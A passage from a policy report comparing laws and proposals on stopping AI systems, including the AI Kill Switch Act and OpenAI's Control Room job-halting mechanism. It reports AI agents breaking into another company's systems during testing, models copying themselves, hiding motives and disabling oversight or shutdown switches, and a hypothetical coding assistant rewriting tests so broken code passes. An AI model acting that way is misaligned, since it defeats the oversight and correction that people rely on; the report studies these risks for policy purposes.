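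Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable. The Code includes loss of control among the risks it names, and this covers losing the ability to shut a model down. Each company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

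South Korea has had a law on emergency shutdown since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request that a developer, provider or user of "intelligent information technology" activate an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

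On paper, this is the most direct power in the laws Perez surveyed. A public official can use it on a running system, and the trigger doesn't depend on the company's own judgement or on a breach of the law. It would fit the hospital case well if patients were in immediate danger, but it would not help the furniture maker, whose agent only loses money.

Companies do not have to build the shutdown mechanism that the official would ask them to use. The science minister may publish a list of minimum protective measures that includes emergency shutdown and recommend that companies adopt them, but companies may ignore the recommendation. A company with no means of shutting down its system might well argue that this was good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated institution prepares to use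 it. The clause that creates the duty to comply specifies no penalty.

Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, obliges AI companies to manage risks, to have a system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and to assign human oversight to "high-impact" AI. These duties seem to presuppose that someone can stop the AI, but the Act doesn't require it. If an investigation shows that a company has broken these duties, the science minister may order it to "cease or correct the violation", and a company that disobeys the order faces an administrative fine.

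Korean officials have had the right to order an emergency shutdown under the older law since 2020. The newer law mentions this power once, in a clause that funds research into how to implement it, so lawmakers evidently thought the technical implementation still needed work.

### Vietnam's rules on serious incidents

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Perez considers it the most complete of the national laws surveyed in assigning duties to stop AI systems. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly "rectify, temporarily suspend, or recall the system" and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. The responsible state agencies may, "when necessary", require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment without waiting for the company to fail to act.

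This is the only law on the list that covers nearly everyone involved. But the developer can choose to fix the system while it runs, and the law sets no time limit beyond "promptly". The power also applies only after a serious incident has happened.

A second power, in Article 35, can be used before anyone is harmed. Systems that were running before the law took effect have a year to comply, or 18 months if they are used in healthcare, education or finance. During that period, the state authority may have a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. Because Article 35 is a transitional rule, this power will lapse in 2027, leaving the authorities with only the power that requires an incident. It would make more sense to keep the preventive power permanently.

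### China's power to suspend services

Chinese rules give regulators firm powers to stop a service, mostly to control information. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault, for example by further training the model. Regulators normally issue a warning first, then public criticism, then an order to correct the problem within a set time. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they may order it to suspend the service.

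These measures would work quickly against a chatbot that produced banned political material. They were not written for faulty payments agents like the furniture maker's, which sends payment orders to the wrong bank accounts but generates no illegal content.

Newer rules address safety more directly. Since 15 July 2026, providers of "human-like interactive" AI, such as companion chatbots, have had to limit functions or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the relevant records. Regulators may suspend new registrations or the service itself, and may order a provider that refuses to correct a fault to stop the service altogether. Providers must also plan how to end a service securely and notify users before it ends. According to Perez, the duty to keep records is the only rule in the survey that even partly addresses what to preserve during a stop.

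China's Basic Safety Requirements for generative AI require providers to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day, but they do not require providers to be able to halt the model itself.

### What American law confers

No US federal statute specifically empowers an official to stop an AI system. An executive order of June 2026 creates a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or permit. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

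Yet the Commerce Department's use of export controls caused Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month. The government can evidently act without a law on stopping AI, but officials then use powers designed for something else, which may suit the situation badly. Export rules concern who may have access to a technology, whereas this dispute was over whether a model's safeguards worked. Using them also left the company without the transparent statutory process that it said should govern such decisions.

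Two state laws deal with frontier models, and neither authorises anyone to stop a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, within 24 hours.

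In California, ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Neither statute specifies what the recipients should do with them. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, whom Perez cites, argue that such reports may remain in state agencies that have limited authority and lack the expertise to respond. A California official could learn that a model had disabled its own monitoring and have no power under SB 53 to order anything in response. The reports could still give another agency, a court or the public a reason to act.

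Another Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, can require a company to stop using an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, a company that licenses its generative AI to others must make sure that the system can label its output as artificial. If the company discovers that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. State and local government lawyers can go to court to make the licensee comply. The rule covers only labelling, but by the four conditions it is one of the more enforceable stopping rules anywhere, because it names the parties, gives a deadline in hours and lets an outsider sue.

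The thirteen companion-chatbot laws, passed in twelve states, require operators to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break. None of the laws requires the operator to end a conversation. This would be among the easiest stops to carry out, because the operator controls the chatbot and nothing else depends on the conversation.

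### The binding rules compared

The table includes SB 53 and the RAISE Act for comparison, although neither contains a power to stop.

| Rule | Who may stop | What | Trigger | Penalty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | The deployer's overseer | A high-risk system | The overseer's judgement | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a provider that supplies no means of stopping | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
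| EU, Article 26 | The deployer | Its own use of the system | Reason to think that use as instructed is risky | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Articles 79 to 83 | A national authority or the AI Office | The system's place on the market, including recall | Usually a risk together with a breach of the Act | Ban or recall; daily penalties where the AI Office is in charge | Since August 2026, with limited effect |
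| EU, Article 93 | The Commission | A general-purpose model's place on the market | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Since August 2026 |
| Korea, Informatization Act | The head of any central agency | A running system or service | Imminent harm to life or body | None in the clause itself | Since 2020 |
| Korea, AI Act | The science minister | A violation, and so perhaps the service | A breach found by investigation | Administrative fine | Since January 2026 |
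| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer, provider or state agency | The system | A serious incident | None in the article itself | Since March 2026 |
| China, generative AI | Provider or regulator | Illegal content, or the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct | Suspension of the service | Since August 2023 |
| China, human-like AI | Provider or regulator | The service | A major security threat; refusal to correct | An order to stop the service | Since July 2026 |
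| California, AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed the system | One licensee's use | The licensee removes the labelling ability | Court order and legal costs | Since August 2026 |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | None | Civil penalty for failing to report | California now; New York from January 2027 |

Under most of these triggers, an authority can act once it has shown that a company broke a rule. That is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, but a new kind of failure may not break any rule. Perez finds only two risk triggers that do not depend on the company's own judgement: Korea's imminent-harm trigger and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems.

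None of these laws gives people outside the company much standing. Under the AI Act, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. A ward nurse who saw the scheduling agent cancelling operations could report it, but the Act would not give her the power to stop the agent or oblige anyone else to stop it because of her report.

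Perez also finds that no law surveyed specifies who may authorise restarting a system, or on what evidence. Companies and officials would have to work this out during the incident, as Anthropic and the US government did in June.

### Voluntary standards

The best-worded stopping provision outside binding law is MANAGE 2.4 in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It describes mechanisms, with responsibilities assigned to particular people, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It covers capability, authority and a trigger in one sentence. It also calls for these mechanisms to be "in place and applied", while many other documents only call for a description of them. But it sets no time limit for stopping a system, so a customer that wrote the item into a contract would be wise to add one.

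ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is weaker on this point. An annex of guidance lists a plan for returning to an earlier version, ways of turning features off, and telling users how and when to override the system, but only as matters to consider. An organisation could therefore follow the standard and still have no quick way to stop a system it runs.

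The OECD's AI Principles recommend mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems. China's Ethics-Safety Guidelines of May 2026 call on service providers to establish emergency intervention mechanisms. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, but it has no provision on halting AI systems.

### Autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is not among Perez's forty, presumably because it governs an older activity that now involves AI. The January 2023 version requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI to weapons that use AI. Those principles include the ability to disengage or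 deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

One of its rules has no counterpart in the civilian laws. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intended must end it or get further instructions from its operator before continuing. The weapon therefore has to stop by default, even if no one notices a fault or gives an order. A similar rule for the invoice agent might cap the number of payments it could make before a person confirmed that they were going to the right accounts.

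The directive binds the Defense Department's own staff and gives no outside body the right to check whether they comply. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that attacks computer networks for the military is exempt.

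## What would the proposed kill-switch laws add?

American laws on frontier models require developers to report incidents but don't give any official the power to stop one. Perez counts three proposals that would fill part of this gap, two from California and one from Congress, and none has become law. The congressional proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, goes furthest. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. As drafted, it probably would not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

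### California's "full shutdown"

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the bill covered models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, and models altered through further training that cost more than $10 million. Wiener was concerned with catastrophes, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does over $500 million of damage.

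Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the capability "to promptly enact a full shutdown". In Perez's summary, that meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative, or modified copy, under the developer's control. A full shutdown would have included a version that the developer had adapted for a bank and ran on its own servers, but the developer would have had no duty to stop a version that the bank had downloaded and adapted in-house. This limit spared developers an impossible task, since nobody can recall published weights, but it left nobody responsible for stopping downloaded copies.

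Including training was sensible because a model in training may already be taking actions in practice environments, so it can do harm before its release. The later federal bill doesn't mention training runs.

SB 1047 also required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". Perez credits it as the first proposal to recognise that a shutdown can itself cause harm. However, a duty to consider a risk is easy to satisfy, and the clause did not specify what a developer should do if a dangerous model was also helping to run a power grid. More usefully, the developer's safety protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, so an outsider could have checked whether the company followed it.

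According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, companies that run large computing clusters would also have had to identify their customers and be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. A second company could then have stopped the same training run. But the bill gave no official the power to order either company to shut anything down. The companies would have made that decision themselves, and the state's Attorney General would have enforced the requirement that they have the capability.

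Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Legislators took a more modest approach in 2025, when committee amendments to a successor bill required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the amendments required only disclosure, so a developer that could not shut down its model could comply by saying so.

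The other Californian proposal, the PAUSE Act of 2026, dealt with companion chatbots. If a user made a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the message in context and decided what to do next. Legislators did not enact it. The bill was narrow, but it set a countable trigger and, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, a condition for restarting.

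### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, according to the text Representative Ted Lieu had prepared by 13 July. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

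The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at current American cloud prices. It binds a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

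Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference, whereas SB 1047 listed what had to stop. The bill's definition of an AI system includes autonomous software that uses a model. If one large company supplied both the model and the program behind the furniture maker's invoice agent, it would have to be able to stop both. If a small software firm supplied the program, that firm would fall below the revenue threshold and the AI company could stop only the model, so the four payment orders already waiting in the program would still go out.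 Perez points out that none of the four measures covers a deployment's servers, processors or power supply, and that the bill does not set an order for applying the measures.

When writing the rule, the Secretary must also consider requiring graduated responses, including slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. For the hospital's scheduling agent, the last option might mean returning to last year's model for the night, which would be far less disruptive than a halt.

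The bill calls the events that matter "covered incidents". Each must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", red-teaming being a deliberate attack on a system to find its weaknesses. There are four kinds:

1. Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
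3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. People lose control of the system, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples are subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one has occurred, he or she may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what it did), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. This is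 the only proposal Perez reviewed that requires a company to preserve such evidence when it stops a system.

Once the company confirms compliance, the department must verify it by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic method. The department must also report the incident and the order to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify whether petitioning suspends the order, but appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they hear a challenge.

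After a hearing, the Secretary may fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the section, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so either maximum fine would exceed what it earned by continuing. If a system earns more than about $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue exceeds even the larger maximum. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue, even before a violation happens.

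| | SB 1047 | PAUSE Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to stop | The developer | The operator, whenever the trigger occurs | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order |
| What stops | Training run, model and derivatives the developer controls | The companion chatbot's replies | Inference, access, one account or the whole system |
| Trigger | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | A second credible crisis expression within 72 hours | For an order, a covered incident |
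| Cost of stopping | The developer considers critical infrastructure | Not a large concern, since one conversation pauses | The Secretary considers critical infrastructure when writing the rule |
| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | Not enacted | In a House committee, late November 2026 |

### A switch that nobody has to test

The bill names the companies it binds and sets penalties that would hurt most of them, but its provisions for checking that a switch works are much weaker. The department must verify only that a company has carried out an order, so a company could go for years without an outsider seeing its shutdown mechanism operate. The bill does not require shutdown drills. The company must preserve evidence, notify users and confirm "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no maximum time for the shutdown itself. The Secretary could presumably write one into the order.

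The duty to audit would arise only after the company's confirmation, so if the company never confirms, no audit is required. The department could still investigate, because it would have the power to subpoena documents and testimony at any time, including to examine a switch before an emergency. A diligent CISA director might therefore use this power to build a decent inspection programme, but the text would not require one.

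The deadlines are also poorly coordinated. CISA's voluntary shutdown standards are due 180 days after enactment, 90 days after the binding rule, so companies would learn that they must have a switch before the government published its advice on what makes a good one. The emergency power does not depend on the rule, so in the first three months the Secretary could order a company to shut down a system before the company had any duty to be able to do so.

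Under a clause on minor violations, "a technical defect that results in a violation" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters may have meant paperwork errors, but a software bug that disables a shutdown mechanism is also a technical defect, and a company could argue that it owes nothing if it fixes the bug by that deadline. Without the clause, 30 days of failure could cost the company $600 million, at $20 million a day. Congress should limit the clause to defects that do not prevent or delay a shutdown.

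Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, supports the bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). He argues that customers will trust developers who can shut down their agents. This may be true, but drivers trust brakes largely because manufacturers and inspectors test them. An AI company's customers would have to rely on the company's word and the absence of any known failure. The bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so a buyer could not look up what the department had found.

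### When an order would be possible

*ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill's trigger in two ways. It quotes the organisation's president, Brad Carson, praising the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The organisation's own summary, which is closer to the bill's text, says an order is possible after a serious incident has occurred. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only where it describes the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring of companies.

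Three of the four kinds of covered incident can happen before anyone is hurt, so requiring an incident first limits the Secretary less than it might seem. If a system hides its actions from its monitors, the Secretary could order a shutdown that day. But if a developer's tests show that its released model would help almost anyone attack a water company, and no one has yet tried, no covered incident has occurred. The Secretary would have to wait or find another law.

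The department must also know about the incident before it can use its emergency power. The federal bill gives companies up to 15 days to report, which is a long time in an emergency. It sets no shorter deadline for urgent cases, whereas California's SB 53 allows only 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. The department could also learn of an incident from a victim or the press.

The revenue test delays coverage further. It counts revenue from the system itself in the previous calendar year, and a model released in January 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026. Read literally, the bill would not cover that model until 2028, when its developer may already have replaced it. The department could treat successive versions as one system or amend the definition, which it must revisit every year. Without either step, the bill would apply mainly to older models, whose behaviour people know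 best. Falling cloud prices would also bring models below the $100 million threshold without making them any safer.

### Would the July incident have counted?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems caused by the July break-in and the June export-control directive, but it is doubtful that the bill addresses those caused by the break-in.

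Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two reasons the bill might not cover the break-in. A covered incident must occur outside structured testing, but OpenAI said that the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The bill also covers systems that a company offers to others, while OpenAI was using an unreleased model.

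The department could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation, with its prompts and scoring, was still running when the agents got out. A court might side with the department, since it would be strange to treat an attack on another company as part of a test that company had never agreed to, but an emergency power shouldn't depend on winning that argument.

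The department would have more trouble with the definition of a covered company, because an internal model earns no revenue from customers. Lieu's office identified the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that was a 2026 model, so it would have had no revenue in 2025 either. There is no obvious way around this in the text. Even under a generous reading, the Secretary could have done little, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Until OpenAI made that connection, no official could have known which company should receive an order.

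Congress could fix most of this in a few lines. The bill could cover any system above the computing threshold that a large company runs, whether or not it has been released, and limit the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the controlled environment. California's SB 53 already has a narrower exclusion for deceptive models. It exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, so deception of the developer during a test of hacking skill would not be exempt.

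The bill also fits the June case poorly. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026, so the model had no revenue from 2025 when the Commerce Department intervened three days later. The government objected to a known way around the model's safeguards. No covered incident had occurred unless officials treated a user's bypassing of those safeguards as the model pursuing an unintended goal.

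### Objections to the bill

The day after the bill was introduced, Charles (2026) raised the fear in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that government could shut down AI technology "on a Whim". The bill gives some protection against that. The Secretary must find that an incident occurred, keep the response proportionate, consult two other officials and report to Congress, and the company can go to court. But the two officials need not agree, and the company's first appeal goes to the official who made the order. The most useful protection is probably the report to Congress, because it must set out the determination behind the order, whereas in June the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

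The bill would not replace the export-control powers that officials used in June, so an administration that found the bill's procedure inconvenient could use those powers again. If the sponsors want shutdowns to follow a fair process, they should make that process the only route in cases the bill covers, with a narrow exception for war or something comparable.

The government could also shut down a system by mistake, and stopping a large model for every customer could do more harm than the original fault. The bill addresses this risk by providing a range of milder measures and requiring the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule. When the Secretary issues an order, however, the bill requires a response proportionate to the incident and does not mention the harm the shutdown itself would cause. A company that petitions at the last permitted moment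 may wait seven days for an answer while its service remains off. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

It also provides no way to end an order that was right when it was issued. A company that repairs its system on the tenth day has missed the 48-hour limit for a petition, and no clause requires the Secretary to look at the repair. The company could only ask the Secretary to lift the order, which the Secretary could presumably do. Requiring a review of each order every few days would help, and would also give hospitals and other customers some idea of when to expect the service back.

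Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but it only partly settles what would be shut off, for the reasons above. The objection seems right about when a shutdown would be justified. Suppose an operator tells a coding assistant to fix a program, and it instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The assistant has pursued a goal that nobody intended, which on a literal reading is a loss of control. Its developer would have to report every such case, and the Secretary would have the power to order a response.

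A defender of the bill could fairly answer that proportionality would prevent a shutdown over a rewritten test, and that a narrow list would miss failures nobody has thought of. But proportionality does not limit the reporting duty, and a department that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. The Secretary could not easily fix this by regulation, because the bill expressly lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems, but not of covered incidents.

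Another objection is that a capable system may resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models can do this by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that they have already tried all three. Supporters treat the same evidence as a reason to pass the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks from technology, cites tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The evidence supports both conclusions. The bill rightly treats sabotage and concealment as incidents in themselves, so the government would not have to wait for damage before acting. But it does not require the switch to be separate from the system it stops, and a company that shuts down its own service would not stop a copy on someone else's server.

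Models that run abroad pose a similar problem, though the bill would reach some of them. The duty to be able to stop inference is not limited to American territory, so a covered company would have to be able to halt its model in its foreign data centres too. The Secretary may also investigate abroad where the law allows. But a foreign company with no American staff or assets could ignore an order, and the bill may not cover a developer that only publishes its weights, because it is unclear whether that counts as offering a system through a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". Lieu seems to accept this limit. In a television interview quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he gave hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which their developers still control, as the reason for urgency.

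### Who should hold the power

The argument for giving CISA this role is that it already deals with attacks on computer networks and infrastructure. Even if CISA isn't chosen, someone needs to be in charge. Perez notes that the executive order of June 2026 spread AI security tasks among Homeland Security, the Secretary of War, the Treasury, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director without naming a lead. Perez also notes that none of them took part when the government caused Anthropic to withdraw its models.

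Putting one body in charge also creates problems. Perez says a single authority would have to keep open channels to every company that controls part of an agent, put their actions in the right order and check that each had worked. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary power over covered companies only. If an agent's program ran on another firm's servers, the Secretary could order the model's developer to stop responding to the program's requests, but could order the other firm to shut the program down only if that firm also met the thresholds. Perez would add an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level, which here means the firm with the servers.

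Other federal proposals would give the power to someone else or apply it at a different stage. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a release is easier than stopping a service, because no hospital yet depends on the model. But it works only if tests find the fault before release, so it can't address a fault that appears a month later. The power to block a release and the power to stop a service would work better together than either would alone.

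A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would act earlier still. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A dedicated department could build expertise that CISA would have to borrow, but it would take years to set up, whereas CISA already exists.

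The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a broader bill on the oversight of frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. No bill text had followed by the end of the month. Lieu's bill has no clause overriding state AI laws. He would accept a federal standard that displaces weaker state rules, but would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

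In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse. His prospects improve after that, because Democrats will control the House from January and, on 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. If he reintroduces the Act, the natural course would be to combine the two bills, so that someone tests the switch before an emergency.

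Public opinion is unlikely to block these laws. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. But the question is easy to agree with because it does not mention the cost or who would hold the power.

### California returns to the question

Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047. The order cites agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to send him recommendations by 16 November on whether several changes to state law would be technically feasible and likely to work.

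One of these is a mandatory "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation checking "on an ongoing basis" that it works. This would fix the main weakness of the federal bill, which requires a check only after an order. The agency must also consider requiring developers to host verifiers on site for periodic audits, requiring independent verification of the safety documents that developers already file, and adding more kinds of loss of control to the incidents they must report. The order mentions covering "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers", so its drafters evidently wanted the definition to include the July break-in.

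The order does not require any company to build a kill switch, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It doesn't define a kill switch or propose who should be able to order its use. It requires the criteria for verifiers to be published, but not the agency's recommendations. Those criteria are not due until 1 May 2027, under a law on independent verification that Newsom signed earlier in September, so a kill-switch law passed early in 2027 would have to wait for its verifiers.

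Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to the next governor and the legislature, which would have to pass any amendment. Congress could also limit what they can do. If the FRONTIER Act became law as introduced, it would probably block new state rules on auditing and incident reporting, and therefore independent checks on a Californian switch. A bare duty to have the switch might survive, because it does not fall clearly into any of the three areas the bill would preempt. California would then have a rule much like the federal one, requiring a switch but no outside testing of it. Under Trahan's revised version, the state could keep the checks as well.

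## What do AI developers promise about stopping their own models?

The leading AI developers have mostly promised not to build or release a model that is too dangerous, and have promised much less about halting one that is already running. OpenAI has described its arrangements for a halt in the most detail, but its fastest mechanism covers internal research, not the models customers use.

### Withholding a model and halting one

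In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety policy for their most capable models. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published one by then.

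A promise to withhold a model helps only before the model is in use. If a developer discovers a danger later, it has to halt or withdraw the model, and its customers need to know who will make that decision and how quickly.

Perez reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) do not provide for halting a running model. Like the Seoul commitments, they only commit the companies to delaying or withholding development or deployment. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard comes a little closer because it contemplates halting or discontinuing a system, but it has no legal force. Perez's survey leaves out Microsoft's frontier safety policy, although METR lists Microsoft among the companies that have one.

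OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quotes a stronger promise from the framework. At the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This covers training runs and tests that may be under way, but not a model that customers already use. The condition for resuming is also weak. Read literally, it would let OpenAI resume once it had specified adequate safeguards and controls, even if it had not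 yet put them into practice.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The final decision therefore rests with executives who also have commercial reasons to continue.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and not among Perez's forty documents, explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. The risks it covers include loss of control, defined as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if its remaining risk is too high. If an incident occurs, response teams will, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain" it. In a serious incident that would probably mean halting the model, but the section on incidents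 doesn't mention a halt, name anyone who could order one or set a time limit.

OpenAI's clearest promise about a model already on the market is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, of which The Next Web reports it is a full signatory. Signatories promise to withdraw or recall a model with unacceptable risks, which goes further than anything Perez found in the companies' own frameworks.

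### A switch for research jobs

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a much more specific mechanism, a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, such as training runs and tests of agents, and can stop any of them. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI stops a model's job. Monitoring software examines the model's reasoning and actions, and either raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers running the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers store recent permissions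 for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

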